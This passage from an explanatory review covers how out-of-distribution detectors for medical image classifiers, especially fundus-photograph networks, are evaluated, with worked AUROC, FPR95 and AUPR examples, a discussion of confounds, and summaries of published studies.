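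Zadorozhny and colleagues also used a graded test. Their familiar patients were on their last day in intensive care, and the OOD groups were patients at increasing numbers of days before discharge. The score should rise with the number of days before discharge, and it did for all but one of their methods. One could do the same with fundus photographs by blurring them in steps. A steady rise is more convincing than a good result on a single OOD group, though it still covers only one kind of change. Zadorozhny and colleagues accept that nobody can test a detector against every possible input.

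### AUROC

Step 6 of the recipe needs a measure of separation. The most common is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose a test has four familiar images with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar ones with scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a familiar image with an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar image with a score of 0.25 beats two of the familiar images, the one with 0.5 beats three, and the other two beat all four. That makes

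(2 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 16 = 13/16 ≈ 0.81.

When AUROC is calculated, a tie between a familiar and an unfamiliar image counts as half a correct ranking. A random score has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar images tend to get the lower scores. Reversing the score after seeing this would mean using the test results to choose its direction.

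The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images flagged (the detection rate) against the share of familiar images flagged (the false-positive rate) as the alarm threshold falls. In the example, the four familiar images set off the alarm when the threshold reaches their scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At those points, the detector has flagged 50%, 75%, 100% and 100% of the unfamiliar images. The average of these four figures is the area under the curve, again 0.81.

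The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no clinic would use. It also barely reflects errors on small groups of familiar images. If a detector flagged every dermatofibroma in HAM10000 as unfamiliar, the AUROC would hardly change, because dermatofibromas make up about 1% of the images. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore advise checking the scores of rare classes separately.

### False positives at 95% detection

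Another measure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A lower FPR95 is better. The example has only four unfamiliar images, so the detector must flag all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold just below 0.25. At that threshold, it also flags the familiar images with scores of 0.3 and 0.6, so the FPR95 is 50%.

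If the unfamiliar images had instead scored 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.8, the AUROC would still be 13/16, because the first three each score higher than three familiar images and the last scores higher than all four. But the FPR95 would fall to 25%, because a threshold just below 0.35 flags all the unfamiliar images and only one of the four familiar ones. So two detectors with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

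Papers differ in which group they call positive. Anthony and colleagues, for example, use a score that is higher for more familiar images, the reverse of an uncertainty score. Reversing both the score and the positive group leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR95. With familiar images as the positive group, the FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In the second version of the example, the detector has to accept every score up to 0.6 to accept all the familiar images. It then also accepts three of the four unfamiliar images, so the FPR95 is 75% instead of 25%.

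### AUPR and the size of the groups

The AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. When OOD images are the positives, recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD. One common way to calculate the area is to go down the list of images from the highest score and note the precision each time an unfamiliar image appears. In the original example the order is

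unfamiliar, unfamiliar, familiar, unfamiliar, familiar, unfamiliar, familiar, familiar.

The precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6 at the four unfamiliar images, and the average is about 0.85.

Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the test had ten copies of each unfamiliar image, it would have 40 unfamiliar images and 4 familiar ones. The AUROC would stay at 0.81 because the scores would overlap exactly as before, but the AUPR would rise to 0.98. The AUPR of a random score would also rise, from 0.5 to 0.91, because it equals the share of positives (here, unfamiliar images) in the test set.

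The effect is just as large with real datasets. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures. If a researcher uses them as positives alongside 1,000 fundus photographs, a score that consists of random numbers gets an AUPR of about

10,000 / 11,000 ≈ 0.91.

Xu and Fan's results contain an example of this. Rate-in, a variant of Monte Carlo dropout that they compared with CUPID, got an AUPR of 0.927 on CIFAR-10. That is no better than chance, which is 0.93 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 770 familiar photographs. Rate-in's AUROC there was only 0.620. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout got a lower AUPR on PAPILA, 0.586, but this is well above chance, which is 0.39 with PAPILA's 488 photographs.

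Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which made the chance level 0.5 in every test. However, most of the photographs a clinic takes are presumably familiar, so precision measured on equal groups would not carry over to the clinic. A reader who knows the sizes of both groups can at least work out the chance level.

### Tuning on the test data

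Most detectors have settings to choose, such as the alarm threshold or the layer that supplies the features, and some include a small classifier that learns to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If researchers tune a detector on one half of an OOD dataset and test it on the other half, it may do well only because it has learned to recognise that dataset. A clinic can't tune a detector this way because it doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar images it will get.

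Cao and colleagues call the assumption behind this practice "overly optimistic". In their tests with unrelated images, they tuned each detector on three randomly chosen OOD datasets and tested it on the others, so a detector tuned on handwritten digits, clothing and noise might be tested on photographs of animals. They consider this more realistic than giving the developer no OOD images, since a careful developer would collect some. In a separate experiment on chest X-rays, the differences between the four best methods shrank quickly as the number of tuning datasets grew. A paper's ranking of methods may therefore partly reflect how much OOD data the researchers had for tuning.

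Their near-OOD fundus tests were weaker in this respect. They list only one collection of badly prepared photographs and one, RIGA, for the unseen disease. They split each OOD collection in half between tuning and testing, so in these two tests they probably repeat the fault they criticise.

The AUROC needs no threshold, but a method's other settings still have to be chosen. Anthony and colleagues tried 3,795 configurations of 40 methods, or about 95 per method. Reporting only the best test result from that many configurations would overstate the method's performance even if all 95 were equally good, because some would score higher by luck.

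### Several differences at once

Suppose a network trained on the Kaggle photographs gives higher uncertainty scores to photographs from ACRIMA. The cause could be an unfamiliar disease, a different camera, or the cropping, since ACRIMA's makers cropped its photographs to the area around the optic disc. The AUROC would be the same whichever of these differences had raised the scores.

Image sets can differ in ways unrelated to medicine, such as file format and original image size. *Peripapillary atrophy classification* lists one of RIGA's Saudi collections as JPEG files and the other as TIFF files. JPEG compression usually discards fine detail and can leave faint patterns that a network might pick up. Original size can also leave traces, since large photographs stay sharper than small ones after resizing. According to *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma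 screening*, ACRIMA's glaucoma images are larger than its normal ones. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* reports sizes from 307,200 to 24 million pixels for the training images of the 2020 ISIC competition.

Holding out one diagnosis within a single dataset removes many of these differences, but perhaps not all. For instance, the Vienna clinic used one of its camera systems mainly to monitor patients with many moles. Images of moles in HAM10000 may therefore also differ from images of other lesions in how they were taken.

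Editing the images gives more control. Anthony and colleagues studied whether the colour of an object in a skin image affects how well detectors work. They trained networks on ISIC images without ink, rulers or colour charts (printed patches placed beside the lesion) and used images with ink or charts as the OOD groups. Images with red charts might also differ from those with black charts in other ways, for example because different clinics took them, so the researchers recoloured the charts. They made red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a lesion. Nothing else in the image changed, including the chart's texture, so any change in the score had to come from the colour. However, these edited images are artificial, and clinics would not receive them in practice.

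### Pictures from an earlier stage of training

Medical imaging networks are seldom trained from scratch. Diaz-Pinto and colleagues, for example, took five networks already trained to classify everyday objects in ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, and trained them further on fundus photographs. This approach needs fewer medical images, which are scarce, but it makes "unfamiliar" ambiguous. A photograph of a truck may be new to the diagnostic task yet resemble thousands of the pictures from which the network first learned its features.

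Cao and colleagues' network was also pretrained on ImageNet. One of their OOD test datasets, Tiny ImageNet, contains shrunken ImageNet pictures, so the network may have trained on some of them at full size. It is hard to say whether this would make them easier or harder to detect. Pretraining might help the network represent such pictures clearly and separate them from retinas, or it might make them seem less unusual.

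The problem is worse for models such as CLIP, which learn from very large numbers of images and captions from the web. Anthony and colleagues left these models out of their study because the training data probably included the public medical datasets or images with similar ink and charts. Few people outside the company that trained such a model can check what the data contained.

### A single training run

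A network starts training from partly random weights and receives the images in random order, so two networks trained on the same data can give different uncertainty scores to the same unfamiliar image.

AUROC can vary widely between runs of the same experiment. Xu and Fan repeated each experiment three times. For PostNet, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution as the evidential networks do, the epistemic score had an average AUROC of 0.685 on ACRIMA, with a standard deviation of 0.154. One standard deviation either way gives a range from 0.53, which is almost chance, to 0.84, and a paper based on a single run could have reported either figure.

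The variation between repeated runs depends on which steps the researchers repeat. The diagnostic network that CUPID shares with two other methods had the same accuracy to three decimal places in all of Xu and Fan's repeats, which suggests that they trained it once and repeated only the later steps. Cao and colleagues ran each test ten times with newly drawn tuning and test images, so the spread in their results reflects the choice of images. Anthony and colleagues trained their networks with 25 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and varied which images they held out. This is the most thorough check of the three, but it requires training 25 networks, which few hospitals would do before choosing one.

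## Why are natural images used as controls, and what does passing show?

Researchers use photographs of everyday objects in two tests. In one, they feed the photographs to a network trained on medical images, such as fundus photographs, and check whether its uncertainty score rises. This tests the network's detector on far-OOD images. The other test uses no medical images. Researchers train a separate network on everyday photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, and check whether the method flags photographs from another everyday collection. This tests the method and the researchers' code, and gives results that they can compare with published ones.

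### Everyday pictures as inputs to a medical network

Natural images are used as controls mainly because nobody disputes that they are unfamiliar to a medical network. Experts could argue about whether RIGA's photographs are unfamiliar to a retinopathy grader, but not about whether a picture of a truck is. Natural images are also free, involve no patient data, and can be used to test any medical network. Cao and colleagues used the same set of unrelated images for their chest X-ray, fundus and tissue-slide networks.

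Clinical systems receive wrong files. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), researchers at VUNO, a company that makes software for reading fundus photographs, list photographs of the outside of the eye, slit-lamp views (magnified pictures of its front) and even chest X-rays. They don't report how often this happens, and none of their examples is an everyday picture. A photograph of a truck is therefore a stand-in for the wrong files that a clinic is likely to receive. Cao and colleagues argue that rejecting such files improves usability as well as safety, since good software handles users' mistakes gracefully.

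If a score can't distinguish everyday pictures, such as trucks, from retinal photographs, a clinic can't rely on it to catch wrong files, and the researchers' code may have a bug. Rate-in fails in this way on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.620.

A pass is harder to interpret. A photograph of a truck differs from one of a retina in colour, outline, texture and sharpness as well as in subject, and any of these differences could produce a high AUROC. A fundus photograph from a new camera, or of an eye with an unseen disease, still has the usual colours and round outline.

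### Blur as a cue

Xu and Fan enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-pixel pictures to 512 pixels, which leaves them blurry or blocky, whereas a fundus photograph of the same size can show thin blood vessels and tiny red spots. A detector could separate the two groups by sharpness alone, and it might fail to flag a sharp, high-resolution photograph of a truck.

*CSI* (2020) includes a test of how far such a cue can go without any neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

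TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j.

A row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 100 and 100 has a total variation of 100² = 10,000. If blurring turns the row into 0, 33, 67 and 100, the total variation falls to 33² + 34² + 33² = 3,334. The "smoothness score" is the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the average for the training images, so it is higher for images that are unusually smooth or rough.

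With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this score had an AUROC of 0.859 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It reached 0.957 and 0.905 on two other popular OOD sets, made by shrinking images from LSUN (photographs of scenes) and ImageNet to 32 × 32 pixels. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced both sets. The CSI researchers found that faulty image processing had left artificial noise in the pictures. When they rebuilt the sets with a proper resizing method, the AUROC dropped below chance for LSUN (0.441) and to slightly above chance for ImageNet (0.528).

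The same fault had inflated the published results of many detectors. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the results on shrunken LSUN images as greatly overestimated, and *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) identifies resizing as a key source of over-optimistic results in general.

These figures don't prove that blur explains any particular result on fundus networks, because bad shrinking adds roughness, whereas enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures removes detail. Researchers could test this by shrinking fundus photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again. If those photographs scored as high as the CIFAR-10 pictures, blur alone would be enough to explain the pass. Researchers could also test the effect of the outline by putting a round black frame on everyday pictures.

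### Outline and dark corners

VUNO's researchers asked how complex a program must be to tell fundus photographs from other images. They gathered 61,143 images from public collections and divided them into two sets.

| | Fundus photographs | Other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal set (training and testing) | 9,108 | 36,801 | 45,909 |
| External set (testing only) | 597 | 14,637 | 15,234 |

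The other images were all medical. They included brain scans, chest and neck X-rays, endoscopy images, and pictures of teeth and skin lesions. Some showed the retina using different methods, either angiography, which uses an injected dye, or ultra-wide-field imaging.

The researchers used fixed rules to compute 39 features of each image, covering brightness, colour and texture, the change from centre to edge, the shape of the visible area, and overall composition. They then trained a set of 100 decision trees on labelled examples to sort the images into fundus and non-fundus, and trained a ResNet-18 on the same task for comparison.

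Both programs had an AUROC of 1.000 at every image size. The three features that most influenced the decision trees were how circular the visible area was, whether all the corners were dark, and how uniform the texture was, none of which requires any knowledge of eyes.

On the external set, the decision trees' accuracy ranged from 0.985 to 0.999 depending on image size, although the abstract gives only 0.999 to 1.000. An accuracy of 0.985 means about 230 wrong answers. Since the AUROC was 1.000, the ranking must have been almost flawless, so the errors came from a badly placed threshold, which the researchers fixed at 0.5, and most of them must be in one group. Either the program rejected more than a third of the fundus photographs, or it let through fewer than 2% of the other images. The published accuracy combines both groups, so we can't tell which.

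The external set is also less independent than its name implies. The researchers write that they didn't use its sources in training, but they list the same collection of skin photographs and the same endoscopy collection, CVC-Clinic, for both sets. They may have divided each collection between the two, but images from one collection tend to share cameras and file formats. Only two of the four external sources were new: IDRiD, which contains fundus photographs from India, and TOP, which contains ultra-wide-field images.

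All the researchers work for VUNO, though they declare no competing interests. They recommend using the decision trees to filter images before diagnostic software analyses them, because the trees needed 31 milliseconds per image without a graphics card, compared with 183 for the network. But loading the image and the model took 173 of those 183 milliseconds, and a clinic's software could keep the model loaded between patients. Without the loading time, the network was slightly faster, at 10 milliseconds compared with 16 for the trees.

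The experiment shows how easy it is to separate fundus photographs from non-fundus images. If a round outline and dark corners are nearly enough, separating fundus photographs from chest X-rays is only a small achievement for an uncertainty score. The high AUROC doesn't directly measure how well uncertainty scores work, because both programs learned from thousands of labelled non-fundus images, whereas an uncertainty score is meant to flag unfamiliar images without such training.

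Such a filter would also miss near-OOD images, because a blurred fundus photograph or one showing an unseen disease has the same outline and corners as any other. It might also reject usable photographs, such as those in ACRIMA, where cropping removes the round outline. The researchers caution that their data may not cover photographs taken with handheld cameras or smartphones.

### Checking a method on everyday pictures first

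In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Berger, Paschali and colleagues first tested several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD set, then tested them on X-rays. Earlier papers had published results for CIFAR-10 paired with SVHN, so the researchers could check that their versions of the methods worked.

The check exposed a problem with DUQ, which scores an image by its distance from a learned centre for each class. Berger and colleagues matched the published results with one network design, but training was unstable with the design they wanted to use. DUQ's AUROC with that design was 0.833, lower than the 0.859 that the smoothness score achieved on the same pair of datasets without a network. Their X-ray results do not include DUQ.

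One of the other methods, ODIN, alters the image before scoring it. It moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the network's highest probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max_k p(k | x)).

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the logarithm of the highest probability changes with each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that change. ODIN then runs the network on the altered image x̃ and uses the new highest probability as its measure of familiarity. The alteration should raise this probability more for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one. ODIN also divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax.

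For the medical tests, Berger and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and trained two kinds of network. One distinguished an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, with fractures as the unfamiliar diagnosis. The other distinguished lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, with fractures and pneumonia as the unfamiliar diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC for each test, averaged over three training runs.

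| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | X-rays, fractures unfamiliar | X-rays, fractures and pneumonia unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.945 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best single-network method on natural images but the worst of the five methods in the first X-ray test. The deep ensemble did worse than chance in the second X-ray test. Only ODIN did well in every test, and almost all of its advantage on the X-rays came from altering the image rather than from temperature scaling.

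Berger and colleagues first suspected that the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly because the feature layer was so large, with 401,408 numbers in the X-ray network and 40,960 in the CIFAR-10 network. Reducing the number of features did not help. They then plotted the features in two dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classes formed distinct clusters, with the house numbers apart from them. In the X-ray network, the two familiar diagnoses overlapped, and the fractures lay largely among them. The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a compact cloud, which the X-ray classes did not form.

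Berger and colleagues' results don't establish that medical images are inherently harder, because their comparison moved from far-OOD to near-OOD images at the same time as it moved from everyday pictures to medicine. House numbers come from a different collection than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and look quite different, whereas the unfamiliar X-rays came from the same collection as the familiar ones and differed only in diagnosis. The diagnostic task was also harder. The networks classified about 95% of familiar images correctly on CIFAR-10 but only 89% and 76% on the X-rays. Testing CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 would have been a closer match, and the smoothness score gets only 0.521 on that pair. Still, a researcher who had picked the best method on house numbers would have picked one of the worst for these X-rays.

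Cao and colleagues found a similar disagreement. The methods that did best in their medical tests were almost the opposite of those that did best in Shafaei and colleagues' 2018 comparison on natural images, even though the two groups used the same code for the methods both tested. After an extensive search over settings, Cao and colleagues attributed the difference to the data and tasks.

### A current example

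Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, ran both kinds of test side by side. Their method, CreWare, produces a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one. For a fundus photograph, the set might include any probability of disease between 0.2 and 0.7.

CreWare compares the features of the new image with those of the training images and gives nearby training images more weight. The weighted share of each class gives a best estimate p̂, and the sum of the weights is the evidence e(x). The credal set is based on all distributions p that satisfy

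KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far p is from p̂, and α is set to 0.95 in these tests. Halving the evidence doubles the permitted divergence, so an image with few similar training images gets a wide set of distributions. The uncertainty score is the highest entropy in that set minus the lowest.

Löhr and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images 28 pixels wide. They compared CreWare with six older credal methods, three of which appear below. CreEns uses the predictions of ten separately trained networks, CreBNN uses ten Bayesian networks, and EffCre alters the logits of a single network. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three runs.

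| Method | CIFAR-10 network: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 network: SVHN | Blood-cell network: tissue slides | Blood-cell network: skin lesions | Blood-cell network: retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreEns | 0.917 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.681 | 0.089 |
| CreBNN | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.337 |
| EffCre | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.258 |
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.906 | 0.962 | 0.995 |

CreEns does very well on everyday pictures, but its AUROC on retinas was only 0.089, which means that a random retina got a lower uncertainty score than a random blood cell about 91% of the time. A threshold meant to stop unfamiliar images would have stopped blood cells before retinas. The order of the six older methods on retinas was exactly the reverse of their order on SVHN. Four of them scored within 0.003 of one another on SVHN, so their order there means little. But the two weakest on SVHN were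 the two strongest on retinas, where both still scored well below chance.

Distance from the training data did not predict difficulty either. Löhr and colleagues classify the tissue slides as near-OOD, because they are microscope images like the blood cells, and the retinas as far-OOD. Yet all six older methods did much better on the slides than on the retinas. So a score that fails on trucks could still be of some use for detecting a new camera.

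CreWare passed all of these tests, which fits its design, since it compares each image with the training data, while most of the older methods rely on disagreement between networks. However, CreWare is the researchers' own method, and the results come from only three runs. The retinal images were the unfamiliar ones in these tests, so the results don't show how well CreWare would detect unfamiliar images for a network that grades retinas.

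### Mislabelled images in the ImageNet benchmarks

Undisputed labels make everyday pictures attractive as controls, but not all natural-image benchmarks have them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) took 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers use as OOD data for networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. They counted the images that showed an object from one of those classes.

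| OOD set | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other cases are accidental, such as a zebra among the striped textures.

Such errors put a ceiling on the score. Suppose a perfect detector gives every truly unfamiliar image a higher score than every familiar one, and can't tell the mislabelled images from other familiar ones. On Species, its AUROC would be about

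0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72.

The errors can also penalise better networks. In one image, a flying fox (a large bat) hangs in front of oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with confidence, which counted as failing to detect an OOD image. A weaker network labelled the bat a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection.

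Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO from 5,879 images they had checked one by one. They also made simple synthetic images to test for specific weaknesses, including some that might matter if a camera failed. Many detectors had trouble with these supposedly easy images, especially methods that did well on natural photographs. A clinic's camera can fail too, so a good result on carefully checked photographs doesn't show that a detector will flag the faulty images it may well receive.

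The familiar dataset also contains errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators found that 655 showed something outside those classes and 962 contained an ImageNet class, but they could not settle on a label for the other 980.

The 655 images are a very hard OOD test. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of network and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried also accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues also point out that cleaned sets such as NINCO still have a weakness, because their unfamiliar images come from outside ImageNet and a detector may pick up differences in how people collected the pictures. Tests that pair fundus photographs from two hospitals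 have the same weakness.

These labelling errors don't affect tests of a fundus network on natural images, because a retinopathy grader has no class for trucks, hay or oranges. They do matter when researchers cite an ImageNet benchmark result as a reason to try a method on medical images.

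## Do uncertainty scores flag unfamiliar fundus photographs?

In 2017, Leibig and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 Kaggle photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, and used the spread across Monte Carlo dropout passes as the uncertainty score. The score was good at flagging photographs that the networks diagnosed wrongly, but poor at flagging pictures that weren't of eyes. Some later scores have done better on unfamiliar images, although the results vary greatly depending on which images researchers choose as unfamiliar.

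### Difficult cases and unfamiliar pictures

Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect any retinopathy (grade 1 or above) and another to detect at least moderate retinopathy (grade 2 or above). They then simulated a clinic that refers the most uncertain photographs to a specialist and lets the network diagnose the rest. The any-retinopathy network was right on at least 90% of the remaining photographs when the clinic referred the most uncertain 20%, compared with about 87% when it referred a random 20%.

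The table shows the effect on AUROC for diagnosis, not for OOD detection. This AUROC is the probability that a random diseased photograph gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a random healthy one.

| Test photographs | Disease to detect | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
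| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any retinopathy | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Worse than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The most uncertain photographs were mostly borderline cases, which were grades 0 and 1 for the any-retinopathy network and grades 1 and 2 for the other network. Photographs from patients whose two eyes had different labels were also referred more often. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, they made up nearly 20% of the referred photographs but about 8% of the rest, even though the network processed one eye at a time.

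Leibig and colleagues also gave the networks 49,101 everyday pictures from ImageNet. Average uncertainty was highest on ImageNet and lowest on Messidor, with the Kaggle test photographs in between. If the score measured unfamiliarity, it would be lower on Kaggle's photographs than on Messidor's, which came from other hospitals. ImageNet's scores also overlapped so much with Kaggle's that no threshold would have separated them well. The separation was somewhat better for the network that detected moderate retinopathy, which had the easier task. The paper shows these results only as graphs, without an AUROC, so they are hard to compare with later ones.

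Messidor's low uncertainty score makes more sense as a prediction of error, since the table shows that the networks diagnosed Messidor's photographs better than Kaggle's. The low score is a failure only if the aim is to detect images from a new source.

Leibig and colleagues suggest that the networks were already uncertain about many Kaggle photographs, so high uncertainty did little to distinguish the unfamiliar ImageNet pictures. They expect uncertainty to separate familiar from unfamiliar images better when the classes are clear-cut, as they are for many everyday objects.

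A later study of autism illustrates this. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five networks on children's retinal photographs, some to distinguish autistic children from others and some to distinguish severe autism from milder forms. They used 962 photographs of eyes with various diseases as unfamiliar images. The uncertainty score was entropy, which is at most 1 bit here.

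| Task | Average entropy, familiar photographs | Average entropy, unfamiliar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic or not | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Severe or milder autism | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The unfamiliar photographs were the same in both rows. The severity ensembles already gave familiar photographs of children's eyes the highest possible uncertainty scores, so no unfamiliar photograph could score higher.

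The result for the screening task needs caution because its ensembles may have learned to recognise how a photograph was taken. They had a diagnostic AUROC of 1.00, and kept it when the researchers blacked out the least important 95% of each image. The photographs of autistic children all date from 2022, whereas the others date from 2007 to 2023 and mostly had panels of text that the researchers cropped out. Whatever the ensembles learned made the familiar photographs easy to classify, and the uncertainty scores distinguished the unfamiliar ones.

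Leibig and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on their networks' features. Its reconstruction error was clearly higher for ImageNet than for the fundus photographs, and slightly higher for Messidor than for Kaggle, as expected from a measure of unfamiliarity. The features therefore contained enough information to reject everyday pictures, but the dropout score reflected little of it.

### Judging a score by its referrals

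Referral has since become a standard way to compare uncertainty scores on fundus photographs. For *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained nine networks per method on the Kaggle photographs and tested them on both Kaggle and APTOS, the Indian collection. They measured how accuracy and diagnostic AUROC changed as the most uncertain photographs went to a specialist.

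On the Kaggle test set, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles did better than the plain output of a single network. On APTOS, results got worse for Monte Carlo dropout and for mean-field variational inference, which learns an average and a spread for every weight. An ensemble of dropout networks gave the best results on both sets, but it requires the combined computation of both methods.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended this work into a larger benchmark called RETINA, in which networks have to detect moderate or worse retinopathy under two kinds of change.

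| | Country shift | Severity shift |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 35,126 from Kaggle | 33,545 from Kaggle, grades 0 to 2 |
| Familiar test photographs | 42,670 from Kaggle | 40,727 from Kaggle, grades 0 to 2 |
| Shifted test photographs | 2,929 from APTOS | 3,524 from Kaggle, grades 3 and 4 |

The severity shift simulates training at a hospital that has few photographs of advanced disease. Band and colleagues took the 1,581 photographs of grades 3 and 4 out of the training set and added them to the 1,943 of those grades already in the test set. The shifted photographs therefore come from the same source as the familiar ones and differ only in the stage of the disease.

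The labels still apply, so a network trained on moderate retinopathy can correctly classify a severe case as "diseased". Band and colleagues expect a good network to do this, but with more uncertainty than usual. However, some signs, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, appear only in advanced disease, so the network's training images won't include them.

The country shift changes both the patients and the equipment. APTOS's photographs are also noisier, with visible artefacts. Preprocessing removes part of the difference by scaling every retina to the same radius, smoothing the image and trimming the edge. The shift might be larger for a network given unprocessed photographs.

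RETINA ranks all the photographs by uncertainty, refers a growing share of them, and measures how well the network diagnoses the rest. A score therefore doesn't have to separate shifted photographs from familiar ones. If the network diagnoses a severe case correctly, keeping that case doesn't hurt the result, however unfamiliar the photograph is. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty as their score because either ambiguity or a lack of knowledge can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

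This suits a hospital better than an AUROC for OOD detection does. However, all 3,524 severe photographs have the same correct answer, "diseased", so a network that called every eye diseased would be right on all of them. Results on the shifted photographs therefore mean little without results on familiar ones. Band and colleagues address this by testing on familiar photographs, shifted photographs and a mixture of both.

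### Unseen diseases and bad photographs

Neither of RETINA's tests includes a disease outside the labels. Cao and colleagues included one, along with unrelated pictures and badly prepared photographs. Many of their methods performed adequately on the unrelated and badly prepared images, but every method had difficulty with RIGA, the glaucoma collection used as the unseen disease.

Cao and colleagues had worse results on chest X-rays, where no method was significantly better than guessing at detecting the diseases withheld from training. That finding concerns only X-rays, but for fundus photographs they also describe the unseen disease as difficult, and they give the scores in a graph. The fundus result is a weak guide to unseen eye diseases because many of RIGA's photographs come from a retinopathy collection and have no glaucoma diagnosis.

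The methods that worked on fundus photographs also differed from those that worked on the other images. On X-rays and tissue slides, the three best methods that used the diagnostic network were more accurate than every method that needed an additional network, such as an autoencoder, but this was not true on fundus photographs. Leibig and colleagues also had success with an autoencoder, but theirs processed the diagnostic network's features. Cao and colleagues' autoencoders processed whole images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, too small to show many signs of disease.

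Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran a more informative test of unseen eye diseases in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*. They trained an evidential network, UIOS, on 6,016 fundus photographs from five eye clinics. It sorts photographs into nine categories: normal eyes, a harmless striped appearance of the retina, and seven diseases.

They set the alarm threshold using 2,008 other photographs from the same clinics. For each possible threshold θ they calculated

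2 × (share of wrong diagnoses flagged) − (share of correct diagnoses flagged)

and chose the θ that gave the highest value, 0.1158. This procedure needs no OOD images, so a clinic could follow it. With nine classes, the uncertainty score is 9 divided by the sum of the nine parameters. A photograph avoids the alarm only if that sum exceeds 9/0.1158 ≈ 78. Each parameter starts at 1 before the network finds any evidence, so the photograph has to supply about 69 units of evidence.

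Wang and colleagues then applied that fixed threshold to a range of images and counted how many it flagged. JSIEC in the table is a public collection of 1,000 photographs covering 39 eye conditions.

| Images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained conditions, same five clinics | 2,010 | 9.75% |
| Trained conditions, JSIEC | 435 | 23.22% |
| Trained conditions, early or ambiguous signs | 3,716 | 47.55% |
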